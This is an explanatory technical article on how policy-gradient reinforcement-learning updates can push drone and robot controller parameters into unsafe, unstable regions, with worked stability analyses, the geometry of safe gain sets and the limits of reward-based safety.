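# Unsafe policy parameters in policy-gradient reinforcement learning: how small updates cause crashes and how updates can be screened

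## How policy-gradient training changes a controller

In reinforcement learning, a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that train a controller by changing the adjustable numbers inside it. They measure how well the controller performs, shift the numbers slightly in the direction that seems to raise performance, and repeat, sometimes thousands of times.

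Each update gives a physical machine a new controller, and some parameter values make the machine too weak, too aggressive or unstable. A drone that hovered well before one round of training may crash after it. Parameter values that break a stated safety condition, such as a limit on the probability of a crash, form an unsafe region. The practical problem is to keep training from moving the parameters into that region.

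### A drone that learns to hold its height

Take a small drone whose only job is to stay two metres above the floor. Many times a second its sensors measure its height and vertical speed, which together make up the state, $s$. The controller turns the state into an action, $a$: an amount of thrust to add to, or take away from, the thrust that balances the drone's weight. A simple rule for this is

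$$\mu = k_p\, e - k_d\, v$$

Here $e$ is how far the drone is below its target and $v$ is its upward speed. $k_p$ sets how hard the drone pushes to correct an error in height, and $k_d$ sets how hard it brakes its motion. The rule is the drone's policy, and $k_p$ and $k_d are its parameters, written together as $\theta$. A neural network policy has far more parameters. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with two hidden layers of 256 units to fly a real drone, and the connections between those two layers alone account for more than 65,000 parameters.

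Policy-gradient learning also needs varied actions, because a drone that always takes the same action in a given state provides no data about the others. The controller therefore draws each action at random from a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The expression $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ denotes the probability (strictly, the probability density) of action $a$ in state $s$ when the parameters are $\theta$.

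One flight from start to finish is a rollout. At each time step $t$ the drone earns a reward $r_t$, for example minus the square of its height error, with a large penalty if it hits the floor. The sum of these over the flight is the return. Training tries to raise the average return:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

$T$ is the number of time steps in the flight. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the flights the policy could produce, which vary because of gusts and random actions.

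A policy that sometimes crashes can have a better average score than one that never does. Suppose one policy wobbles and scores −10 on every flight, while another scores −2 on 95 flights out of 100 and crashes on the other five, scoring −100 each time. The second policy has the better average, −6.9, so training on $J$ alone favors it. A heavier crash penalty would reverse the order, but somebody has to choose the penalty, and Papini (2020) points out in *Safe Policy Optimization* that in safety-critical work a large loss may be intolerable even if gains elsewhere offset it.

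### From recorded flights to new parameters

The update itself is one line:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha g$$

The current parameters are $\theta$ and the new ones are $\theta'$. The vector $g$ estimates the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. It has one entry per parameter, so for the drone it has one for $k_p$ and one for $k_d$. The step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number that sets how far the parameters move.

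The difficulty is in finding $g$. An engineer cannot simply differentiate $J$, because the return depends on motors, air and floor, for which there is usually no exact formula. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a way round this with a class of algorithms called REINFORCE. The probability of a whole flight is a long product: the probability of the starting state, times the probability of each action given the state, times the probability of each next state given the action. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the action terms in that sum contain $\theta$. The physics terms do not, so they vanish on differentiation, and what remains is

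$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $R$ is the return of the flight and $\nabla$ means the list of slopes, one for each parameter. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the score. It is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. Multiplying it by the return weights that direction by how well the flight went.

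In practice the drone makes $N$ flights, and the average over those flights replaces the expectation:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (R_i - b) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

The index $i$ counts flights. The baseline $b$ is a reference level, commonly the average return of recent flights. The update makes a flight's actions more likely if its return is above $b$ and less likely if it is below. Subtracting $b$ doesn't change the average of $g$ as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the actions being evaluated, and a good choice of $b$ makes the estimate much less noisy.

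For a bell-curve policy, the score of the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. In a worked example, the drone is half a metre low and not moving, and $k_p$ is 0.4, so the rule gives a mean of 0.2 newtons of extra thrust. With $\sigma$ at 0.1, the random draw is 0.25, so the score of the mean is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. Because $k_p$ is multiplied by the height error of 0.5 in the mean, the score for $k_p$ is 2.5. If the flight's return is −8 and the baseline is −10, this time step contributes 2 × 2.5 = 5 to the estimate. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, that raises $k_p$ from 0.4 to 0.405. If the return were −12, the same draw would lower $k_p$ to 0.395. A real update sums these terms over every time step and averages the sums over all the flights.

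The same return multiplies every score in the flight, including those of actions that had nothing to do with the outcome. Williams noted that spreading credit evenly in this way makes learning over long episodes especially slow. A common refinement multiplies each action's score by only the rewards that come after it. Williams also proved that, with one step size $\alpha$ for all parameters, the REINFORCE update averaged over possible batches of flights equals $\alpha$ times the true gradient. The update from a single batch may point in a different direction.

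### The training cycle

In each round of training, the drone flies, say, twenty times with $\theta$ fixed. A computer records every state, action and reward, calculates $g$ from the recordings, adds $\alpha g$ to $\theta$, and loads the new parameters onto the drone. The drone then flies twenty more times with the new policy, because the formula for $g$ is an average over flights of the current policy, and the old recordings came from the previous one.

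Methods that work this way are called on-policy, and they need a great many flights. Off-policy methods reuse old recordings, which often cuts the amount of data they need by a factor of ten, according to *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends on-policy learning where simulation is easy to run and often favors off-policy learning on real robots. Reusing data reduces the number of flights, but the machine still has to fly the intermediate policies to collect new data.

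Ren and colleagues ran a fast version of the cycle on hardware. Their drone sent its flight data to a workstation, which spent about three seconds correcting a model of the drone's physics and about six more improving the policy. The drone could keep flying during this time. They computed the gradient by differentiating through the learned model rather than from scores, but the loop of flying, recording and updating was the same. Over roughly 100 seconds of flight, the top speed on a back-and-forth course rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second. This took about a dozen rounds of updating, and the drone also had to survive flying with each intermediate policy.

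In most machine learning, the intermediate versions of a model are not used, so an image classifier that gets worse halfway through training and then recovers harms nobody. Papini observes that in reinforcement learning on a real system, by contrast, the intermediate solutions have "very concrete consequences", and the quality of the final one may be irrelevant by itself. Performance also does not reliably improve during training. In *SLowRL*, a study of fine-tuning for four-legged robots, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy "may temporarily or permanently degrade during refinement". After more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a walking robot and a model race car, As and colleagues describe how naive fine-tuning on the real machine can erase skills the controller had learned in simulation.

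### Unsafe actions and unsafe parameters

A drone can be damaged during training in two ways. In the first, the gains $k_p$ and $k_d$ are sound, but the random part of the action cuts the thrust when the drone is close to the floor. If the drone survives, the next action pulls it back towards its target. Papini calls this active risk because it comes from deliberate exploration, and distinguishes it from the risk that comes from knowing too little about the environment. Flying the drone higher or making $\sigma$ smaller reduces the active risk.

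The other danger is a bad update. Suppose a noisy estimate of $g$ pushes $k_d$ below zero. The term that slowed the drone's motion now amplifies it, so each swing about the target is larger than the last (the exact stability limits depend on the drone's physics). Setting $\sigma$ to zero does not help, because the centre of the bell curve is itself wrong and stays wrong in every flight until somebody changes the parameters again. This second danger is the one that matters when choosing and screening updates.

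*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) describes a quadcopter experiment in which a learning algorithm switched during flight among controller gains constructed beforehand to keep the vehicle within safe limits. As the share of random choices rose from 10% to 30% to 100%, the average total reward fell from about −1,914 to −2,143 to −2,353, and the number of switches rose from 206 to 987. The quadcopter flew worse but stayed safe throughout, because every available setting was safe. Only the choice among approved gains was random, so the result does not show that random thrust commands would be safe. It does show that much of the safety can come from the set of parameters rather than from cautious exploration.

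A controller can also behave safely when its policy parameters are unsafe. Engineers often place a filter between the policy and the motors that replaces any dangerous command with a safe one. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, object that such methods do not certify that the parameters are safe. A drone with a good filter may fly safely on a policy that would crash it within seconds if the filter failed.

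The two dangers are partly linked. The score has $\sigma^2$ in its denominator, so cutting $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the random variation in actions ten times smaller but the typical score ten times larger. If $\alpha$ stays the same, the updates become more erratic, so an engineer who reduces $\sigma$ to make each flight safer may make the next policy less safe. Some algorithms also learn $\sigma$, so an update can make the policy unsound by making $\sigma$ too large.

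### Why anyone trains on a real machine

A crash in a simulator does no damage. The program returns the virtual drone to its starting point, and the failed flight supplies data for training. Thousands of copies can fly at once. *Crazyflow* (2026), a drone simulator, is fast enough to train a stabilising policy from scratch while a real drone falls. In tests, a drone was thrown into the air, training took under half a second, and the drone received the parameters in time to recover in 85% of 20 attempts. Policies trained in simulators have also worked on real vehicles for years. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a neural network to steer a real quadrotor between waypoints and steady it after a throw by hand.

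Learning on hardware looks crude by comparison. *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used a learned model of the drone rather than policy gradients. In many early flights, the drone tipped past 40 degrees and an emergency stop cut the motors to limit damage. Batteries also run down, parts wear out, and somebody has to pick the drone up and put it back.

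The reason to train on the real machine despite the risk is that simulators can be inaccurate. Papini notes that for many applications, nobody can build a reliable one. As and colleagues single out tasks that involve a lot of physical contact or camera images of cluttered scenes. Even a simulator that starts out accurate becomes less so as the machine changes. Ren and colleagues list wear, falling battery charge and complex airflow among the causes. They tested this by clipping the propellers of a 192-gram drone and hanging a 60-gram weight on it. The existing policy tracked its course badly, but a single round of updating on the new flight data sharply reduced the error.

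A simpler alternative to updating the policy on the real machine is to vary the simulated robot's mass, friction and other properties at random during training, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of machines. This works well enough to be standard practice. Daneshmand and colleagues object that it tends to produce overcautious policies that leave some of the robot's ability unused, and it cannot cover conditions outside the range its designers chose. Whether the extra performance justifies updates on the real machine depends on the task, and it may well not for a drone that only has to hover.

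Learning from scratch on a real system is "highly unsafe", according to As and colleagues. People who train on hardware usually train the policy in simulation first and fine-tune it afterwards. The first policy to run on the hardware is therefore normally competent, but the updates that follow can make it worse. Daneshmand and colleagues applied standard fine-tuning, without safeguards, to a trotting policy that they had deliberately left fragile, and counted an average of 14.25 falls and other failures per training run.

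## When a drone controller's parameters become unsafe

The height-holding drone is simple enough for an engineer to work out its unsafe parameters by hand. The example that follows is an illustration with round numbers, not a reported accident. The drone now hovers 1 metre above the floor, and its controller commands a vertical acceleration $u$ instead of a thrust:

$$u = b - k_p\,x - k_d\,\dot{x}$$

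Here $x$ is the height error (the height minus the 1-metre target), so the drone is on the floor when $x = -1$. Its rate of change, $\dot{x}$, is the vertical speed. The offset $b$ is zero when the hover thrust balances the weight, and negative when the thrust is too low, for example because the battery is weak.

The motors take time to respond. The drone's actual acceleration, $\ddot{x}$, moves towards the command at a rate that depends on the motor lag $\tau$, here 0.1 seconds:

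$$\tau\,\dddot{x} = u - \ddot{x}$$

Putting the two equations together gives

$$\tau\,\dddot{x} + \ddot{x} + k_d\,\dot{x} + k_p\,x = b$$

To find out whether a disturbance dies away, an engineer tries motions of the form $e^{\lambda t}$. Such a motion shrinks if the real part of $\lambda$ is negative and grows if it is positive. The values of $\lambda$ that fit the equation are the roots of a cubic, $\tau\lambda^3 + \lambda^2 + k_d\lambda + k_p = 0$, and there is no need to solve it. According to a standard test, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, the roots of $\lambda^3 + a_2\lambda^2 + a_1\lambda + a_0$ all have negative real parts exactly when the three coefficients are positive and $a_2 a_1 > a_0$. Dividing the drone's cubic by $\tau$ and applying the test leaves

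$$0 < k_p < \frac{k_d}{\tau}$$

With $k_d = 0.5$, the drone is stable for any $k_p$ between 0 and 5.

The upper limit exists because corrections arrive late. A correction delayed by $\tau$ seconds is based on where the drone was $\tau$ seconds earlier, so it adds a little energy to the swing. The delay acts roughly like negative damping of size $k_p\tau$, which counteracts the controller's real damping, $k_d$. Once $k_p\tau$ exceeds $k_d$, each swing is larger than the one before.

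### Too weak and too aggressive

The table shows the drone at four values of $k_p$, with $k_d$ fixed at 0.5. The last column assumes a thrust shortfall of $b = -2$ m/s², about a fifth of hover thrust.

| $k_p$ | A swing about the target | Resting height with the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | halves about every 4.6 s | 0 m, on the floor |
| 4 | halves about every 14 s | 0.5 m |
| 5 | neither grows nor shrinks | none |
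| 8 | doubles about every 5 s | none |

At $k_p = 2$ the controller is stable but too weak. The height correction cancels the shortfall only at $x = b/k_p = -1$, which is floor level. The drone sinks slowly if the battery fades slowly, but if the shortfall is sudden, it is still moving when it reaches the floor and hits it in a little over a second. In a neural network, $b$ would usually be a learned parameter too, so an update could create the shortfall even with a good battery.

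At $k_p = 8$ the controller is too aggressive. A swing of 0.25 metres doubles twice in about 10 seconds, reaching 1 metre, and the drone then hits the floor at the bottom of the swing, even without any shortfall.

For this shortfall, the usable values of $k_p$ lie between 2 and 5, but even at $k_p = 4$ a sudden shortfall would take the drone within a few centimetres of the floor before it recovered. With a shortfall of 5 m/s², no value of $k_p$ would work. An engineer could raise $k_d$ to widen the usable range, or add an integral term, which removes a steady offset by building up a correction for as long as the error lasts. Both have limits. For example, a second lag of 0.1 seconds, perhaps in the sensors, would cap $k_d$ at 20 even with $k_p$ close to zero.

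The limits also depend on the particular drone and its condition. If worn motors doubled the lag to 0.2 seconds, the highest stable $k_p$ would fall from 5 to 2.5, and a drone flying safely at $k_p = 4$ would become unstable without any update to its parameters.

### What an aggressive policy does to a real drone

In the height example, the whole drone swings up and down every two or three seconds. On real hardware the oscillation is often much faster and most visible in the motor commands. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, El Mabsout and Mancuso, 2021) studies networks that control how fast a quadrotor rotates. The paper first tests standard algorithms on a toy problem in which the right action equals the error. The resulting policies acted almost like an on-off switch, pushing hard one way or the other even when the error was small, so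 they flipped back and forth around the target. In the height example, this corresponds to a very large $k_p$ near zero error.

Mysore and colleagues then flew three kinds of controller on a real drone. One was trained with their own method, CAPS. Another was a PID controller, the conventional design with proportional, integral and derivative terms. The third was the best network from Neuroflight, an earlier project whose developers had engineered the training reward to encourage smooth control.

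| Controller | Mean tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current (amps) | Roughness of motor signal (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| CAPS | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The roughness score is an average of the frequencies in the motor signal, weighted by their strength. On the real drone, Neuroflight tracked the pilot's commands about as well as the PID controller but drew nearly three times the current. It had the lowest error of the three controllers in simulation, 7.30 against 11.41 for PID, but that error did not predict its problems in flight. Mysore and colleagues report that the oscillations could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable, and that only a handful of networks trained the Neuroflight way were fit to fly.

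CAPS subtracts two penalties from the training objective:

$$J_{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T \,\lVert \pi_\theta(s_t) - \pi_\theta(s_{t+1}) \rVert - \lambda_S \,\lVert \pi_\theta(s_t) - \pi_\theta(\bar{s}_t) \rVert$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the action the policy takes in state $s$. The first penalty grows as consecutive actions differ more. The second grows as the policy's actions in $s_t$ and in a slightly altered copy of it, $\bar{s}_t$, differ more. $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ weight the two penalties. For the height-holding drone, two states 1 centimetre apart produce commands that differ by $0.01\,k_p$, so the second penalty discourages high gains.

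All ten networks that Mysore and colleagues trained with CAPS were fit to fly. Their average tracking error was nearly twice Neuroflight's, but it was still under 10 degrees per second and acceptable for flight. Smoothness did not prevent the opposite fault, too little thrust. The simulator did not capture all of the drone's dynamics, and the team had to add a reward for keeping thrust above roughly 30% so that the real drone could hold itself up against gravity.

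A simpler remedy for a jittery signal would be to filter it on its way to the motors, but a filter adds delay, and in the height example a longer delay lowers the highest safe gain. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained network in their toy problem, some caused mild overshoot and one caused a complete loss of control. According to them, the network had learned to control a system that responded in a particular way, and it overcompensated when the response changed.

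### The same gain from different weights

Policy-gradient training of a neural network doesn't adjust $k_p$ directly. It adjusts weights, and the gain depends on several of them at once. The smallest network that shows the effect multiplies the height error by a weight $w$, passes the result to a single hidden unit, and multiplies again by a weight $v$. If the unit simply passes on what it receives, the gain is

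$$k_p = w\,v$$

Suppose an update adds 0.3 to each weight. If both weights start at 1, the gain goes from 1 to 1.69 and the drone stays stable. If both start at 2, the gain goes from 4 to 5.29, past the limit of 5. The same update changes the gain almost twice as much in the second case, because adding $\delta$ to each of the weights $w$ and $v$ changes their product by $\delta(w + v) + \delta^2$.

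Two networks can also make a drone fly identically but differ in how close they are to causing a crash, so watching the flights would not reveal the difference. Weights of 2 and 2 give a gain of 4, and so do weights of 10 and 0.4. After an update that adds 0.3 to each weight, the first pair gives a gain of 5.29 and the second gives 7.21.

The safe region in this case is the set of weights with $0 < wv < 5$. It has two separate pieces, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Flipping both signs leaves the gain unchanged, so the pieces are mirror images of each other. A small-step search that starts in one piece can't reach the other without passing through a gain of zero or less.

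Each piece is also non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two safe points can leave the safe region. For example, weights of 0.5 and 8 are safe, as are weights of 8 and 0.5, and both pairs give a gain of 4. At the midpoint, both weights are 4.25 and the gain is about 18, which is unsafe.

### The shape of the safe region

These shapes also arise without product formulas. In *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains*, Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019) studied linear systems with one input, where the controller multiplies each measured quantity by a gain. When the controller measures the full state, the set of stabilising gains is connected, so an engineer can move from any stabilising setting to any other without leaving the set. The set is also convex when there are two state variables, but generally not when there are three or more.

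In their example, one controller gives the cubic $\lambda^3 + 5\lambda^2 + 5\lambda + 24$, which passes the Routh–Hurwitz test because $5 \times 5 = 25$ exceeds 24. Another gives $\lambda^3 + \lambda^2 + \lambda + 0.9$, which passes because 1 exceeds 0.9. Averaging the two controllers' gains gives $\lambda^3 + 3\lambda^2 + 3\lambda + 12.45$, which fails because $3 \times 3 = 9$ is less than 12.45. The height-holding drone avoids this problem only because it has two gains. If it also fed back its own acceleration, all three coefficients could be set freely and its safe region would be non-convex too.

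Bu and colleagues also found that when a controller acts at fixed intervals, as a computer does, the set of stabilising gains is bounded, so sufficiently large gains always destabilise the system. If the controller acts continuously, some combinations of gains can grow without limit while the system stays stable.

The set of stabilising gains can be disconnected when the controller receives only part of the state. Bu and colleagues proved that for a system with $n$ state variables, one measurement and one gain, the stabilising gains form at most $n/2$ separate intervals, rounded up. *Connectivity Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Static Decentralized Controllers* (Feng and Lavaei, 2020) gives a three-variable system that reaches the maximum of two. Gains between about −7.0 and −5.9 stabilise this system, and so do all gains below about −14.2. Tests of −6.5 and −20 would find both safe,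 even though some gains between them, such as −10, do not stabilise the system.

Restricting the controller can also break up a connected region. In a two-variable system, Feng and Lavaei fixed one of four gains at zero, and the connected set of stabilising controllers split in two. One of the remaining stability conditions restricted the sign of a product, much like the condition on $w$ and $v$.

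The most extreme cases come from decentralised control, in which each part of the controller receives only its own measurements, as in a group of drones that don't share data. For one family of systems, Feng and Lavaei proved that the number of separate pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Aggressive Local Search for Constrained Optimal Control Problems with Many Local Minima* (2019) puts the minimum for $n$ variables at the $n$th Fibonacci number, counting from $F_0 = F_1 = 1$, which gives 5 pieces for four variables and 10,946 for twenty. In *Escaping Locally Optimal Decentralized Control Polices via Damping* (2019), searches from 1,000 random controllers for a four-variable system of this kind ended at five different solutions. The outcome of gradient-based learning then depends heavily on where it starts, as Bu and colleagues also point out.

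The systems with exponentially many separate safe regions are mathematical constructions with little natural damping, so they don't show that a typical drone has thousands of such regions. Feng and Lavaei also proved that a sufficiently damped system has one connected safe region, however its designers restrict the controller. In the four-variable experiment, modest extra damping eliminated the inferior solutions.

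Controllers with internal memory are a milder case. Reversing the sign of everything the controller stores and everything it reads back leaves its commands unchanged. *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2021) describes this kind of symmetry, in which different parameters produce identical behaviour. *Connectivity of the Feasible and Sublevel Sets of Dynamic Output Feedback Control* (2022) proves that the acceptable parameters form at most two separate pieces when such a controller has as many memory variables as the system has state variables and must keep the amplification of disturbances below a set level. If there are two pieces, this kind of symmetry maps one onto the other.

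The simplest example there has one state variable and one memory variable. If the system is unstable on its own, the controller must always act, and the product of the parameter that writes to memory and the one that reads from it must be below −1. Neither parameter can then pass through zero, so the safe region has two separate pieces. If the system is stable on its own, the product can be zero and the pieces join. Tightening the limit on amplification from 50 to 2 shrank the safe region in both cases.

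Extra parameters can also connect the disconnected regions. If the tiny network had a second hidden unit, so that $k_p = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2$, training could in principle shift the whole gain onto the second unit, flip the signs of $w_1$ and $v_1$, and shift the gain back without changing the drone's behaviour. So for large networks, disconnected regions are probably less of a worry than curved boundaries and uneven sensitivity to weight changes.

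Nobody can draw the boundary between safe and unsafe parameters for a network of realistic size. The quadrotor policy in *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*, for example, had 5,636 parameters and turned 18 numbers describing the drone's state into four rotor thrusts. An engineer usually has to run the policy with a given set of parameters to find out whether they are safe.

### Which policies count as unsafe

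So far "unsafe" has meant that the drone is unstable or crashes. An algorithm needs a more exact definition, so researchers usually choose a function $g(\theta)$ and define the unsafe region as the set of parameters $\theta$ for which $g(\theta) > 0$. Three common choices of $g$ give different unsafe regions.

One way to define safety is by stability. Cao and colleagues use a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from rest and behaves like stored energy. Under their definition, a policy is safe if, from every state in a chosen region, its command is within the motors' limits, the next state is still inside the region, and the function decreases by at least a set amount. The choice of region matters. In one test, they designed an aggressive, noisy controller to move a simple mass, with a limit on how hard it could push. It could still bring the mass to rest from some starting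 states, but it failed from a large share of the states that a gentler controller could handle.

*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) applies the stability definition to a finite set of control laws that all share one Lyapunov function. Switching back and forth between two stable controllers can cause instability, but with a shared function the vehicle stays within its limits whatever the order of switching, as long as the model of the vehicle is accurate.

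Another choice is a limit on crash probability:

$$P(\text{crash during a flight}) \le \delta$$

The third is a limit on average cost, where each time step adds a cost $c_t$ if something undesirable happens, such as flying below half a metre:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limiting the average cost is not equivalent to limiting the probability of a violation. Suppose each unsafe time step adds 1 to a flight's cost. A policy that flies too low for one step in every flight has an average cost of 1, and so does a policy that is perfect in 99 flights out of 100 but spends 100 steps on the floor in the other. The first policy breaks the height limit in every flight and the second in only 1% of flights, but any limit on average cost would allow either both policies or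 neither.

An engineer can use a cost limit to enforce a crash limit. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the average number of unsafe steps, so keeping that average at or below $\delta$ also keeps the probability at or below $\delta$. But the cost limit can be much stricter than necessary. If a crashed drone lies on the floor for 20 time steps on average, a limit of 0.05 unsafe steps per flight allows crashes in only 0.25% of flights, not 5%. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless trained with a cost. Using the crash limit directly tended to stall learning, possibly because recording only whether each flight was safe provides little information.

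The example drone can be safe under one definition and unsafe under another. With $k_p = 2$ and the thrust shortfall, it is stable but crashes every time, so it would pass a stability test. With $k_p = 8$ and a starting swing of 0.25 metres, it is unstable, but in a five-second flight the swing grows only to half a metre and the drone never touches the floor, so it would meet a limit on crashes in flights of that length. For a real drone, it makes sense to require both tests and to make the test flights long enough for a slow oscillation to grow.

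Some methods use only a part of the safe region that is easy to describe. *SafeAdapt* (2026) starts from a policy already known to be safe and builds a box around its parameters, with a lower and an upper limit for each one. Every policy in the box provably meets the safety specification for the original task, and the method clips each parameter separately to stay inside. Because the true boundary of the safe region is usually curved, the box leaves out some safe policies.

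### Higher return with more crashes

The average return, $J$, includes none of these definitions, so training can still produce a policy that crashes more often. For example, a policy that earns 0 in the 5% of flights where it crashes and 110 in the rest averages $0.95 \times 110 = 104.5$, which is more than a policy that never crashes and earns 100 on every flight.

With these rewards, the riskier policy has the higher average reward at any crash rate below about 9%. At a crash rate of 5%, a crash would have to score below −90 for the safer policy to have the higher average. The recorded average can also be higher than the true one. At that crash rate, a batch of 20 flights has a 36% chance of containing no crash, and the training log would then show an average of 110.

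The return can favour rough control too. Mysore and colleagues tested the DDPG algorithm on a simulated pendulum with and without their smoothness penalties. DDPG scored better on average without the penalties (−146 against −188), but its control signal was almost seven times as rough. The task's reward penalised rough control too little to offset the gain from moving towards the goal faster.

Mestres and colleagues saw the trade-off when they trained a controller for a small Crazyflie drone in simulation. The drone had to reach a series of hover targets in an arena with obstacles, some of which moved towards it. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, with penalties for collisions and for coming too close to an obstacle. The resulting policies still had higher return at the expense of safety. Larger penalties made training unstable, though the researchers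 acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped. When they trained a humanoid robot to squat, PPO with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe as their own constrained method. But the right penalty size varied greatly between tasks, and they had no clear way to choose it in advance.

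## How small updates lead to a crash

An update can lower the return and cause crashes even if it starts from a good controller and changes each parameter only slightly. One reason is that the return may hardly change at the edge of the safe region, so its gradient doesn't point away from the danger. Gradient estimates are also noisy, and steps can be too long. After a bad update makes the drone crash, the failed flights may be poor data for correcting the policy.

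### The cost at the edge of stability

In one well-studied case, the training objective itself keeps the parameters away from instability. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the controller is a table of gains, $K$, that multiplies the state:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad u_t = -K x_t$$

Training minimises a cost instead of maximising a return. The cost adds up squared errors and squared control effort over a flight that never ends:

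$$C(K) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t\right)\right]$$

The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set how much errors and effort count toward the cost. If the state is a single number that starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor $\rho$ at every step, the squared errors are 1, $\rho^2$, $\rho^4$ and so on, which add up to $1/(1-\rho^2)$. The total is about 5 when $\rho$ is 0.9 and about 50 when it is 0.99. When $\rho$ reaches 1, the error stops shrinking and the total is infinite. *LQR through the Lens of First Order Methods* (2019) proves more generally that the cost grows without limit as the gains approach the edge of stability.

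In *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) showed that this barrier is enough to make learning safe if the first controller is stable, the gradient is exact and the steps are small enough. Gradient descent then reaches the best controller, even though the set of stable controllers isn't convex. Each step lowers the cost, and every controller that has a cost no higher than the first one's lies some distance inside the edge of this set. *Hidden Star-Convexity in Policy Optimization for Gain-Scheduled LQR* (2026) extends the barrier to gains that change with operating conditions, and *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) extends it to controllers that use past measurements and have to stabilise several systems at once.

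How small the steps must be depends on the starting point. For the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient, Fazel and colleagues use the step size

$$\eta = \frac{1}{\lVert R\rVert + \lVert B\rVert^2\, C(K_0)/\mu}$$

where $C(K_0)$ is the cost of the first controller and $\mu$ measures how widely the starting states vary. A controller near the edge has a high cost, so it needs short steps.

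The height-holding drone shows why. The table gives its squared height error added up over time, with $k_d = 0.5$ and no penalty for control effort. In the middle two columns, the drone starts 0.25 metres from its target. In the last column, it starts on target and suddenly loses 1 m/s² of thrust, about a tenth of what it needs to hover.

| $k_p$ | Endless flight | 5-second flight | 5-second flight with lost thrust |
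|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 4.9 | 3.1 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 8 | infinite | 0.32 | 0.14 |

For a flight with no time limit, the cost climbs steeply as $k_p$ nears the stability limit of 5. At 4.99 the cost is 31, and its slope is about 3,100 per unit of gain. A step size of 0.002 would change $k_p$ by 0.0006 at $k_p = 4$. At 4.99 the same step size would lower $k_p$ by more than 6, making the gain negative, which is also unstable. If the step size is fixed, a steep rise in cost near one edge of the safe region can therefore cause an update that moves the parameters past the opposite edge.

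Real training flights have a finite length, so the cost has no barrier at the stability limit. With 5-second flights, the cost rises gently past the limit, and at $k_p = 8$ the drone never reaches the ground. The last column is worse, because the cost keeps falling as the gain passes the limit. With a higher gain, the drone sags less when it loses thrust, and five seconds is too short for the growing oscillation to cancel that advantage. Exact gradient steps on these flights would therefore move the gain out of the stable region.

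Discounting has a similar effect. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz, 2021) uses the fact that a discounted cost equals the ordinary cost of a system with extra damping, where $\sqrt{\gamma}A$ and $\sqrt{\gamma}B$ replace $A$ and $B$. The discounted cost is finite as long as errors grow by less than a factor of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 commands a second, a swing can double every 2.8 seconds and still have a finite cost. The drone's swing at $k_p = 8$ takes about 5 seconds to double, so its discounted cost is finite even though the swing keeps growing.

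Changing the weights in the cost doesn't reliably fix this. Perdomo and colleagues proved that for any choice of weights, and any discount heavy enough to make a certain unstable system look stable, there is a version of the system whose best discounted controller is unstable. Their solution is to raise $\gamma$ in stages. Training starts with a discount so heavy that even a controller that does nothing has a finite cost. After each round, the algorithm raises $\gamma$ until the current controller's cost is 2.5 to 8 times what it was, then trains again. This repeats until $\gamma$ reaches 1. For linear systems, the final controller is provably stable. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) extends the method to a single controller for several systems. The early controllers may well be unstable on the undiscounted system, so the method is for simulators.

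Capped penalties also remove the barrier. If every crash scores −100, the return can't fall below a fixed level, however unstable the policy becomes. These conditions are common in deep reinforcement learning. For example, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used PPO with a discount factor of 0.99 and limited each scaled reward to between −10 and 10.

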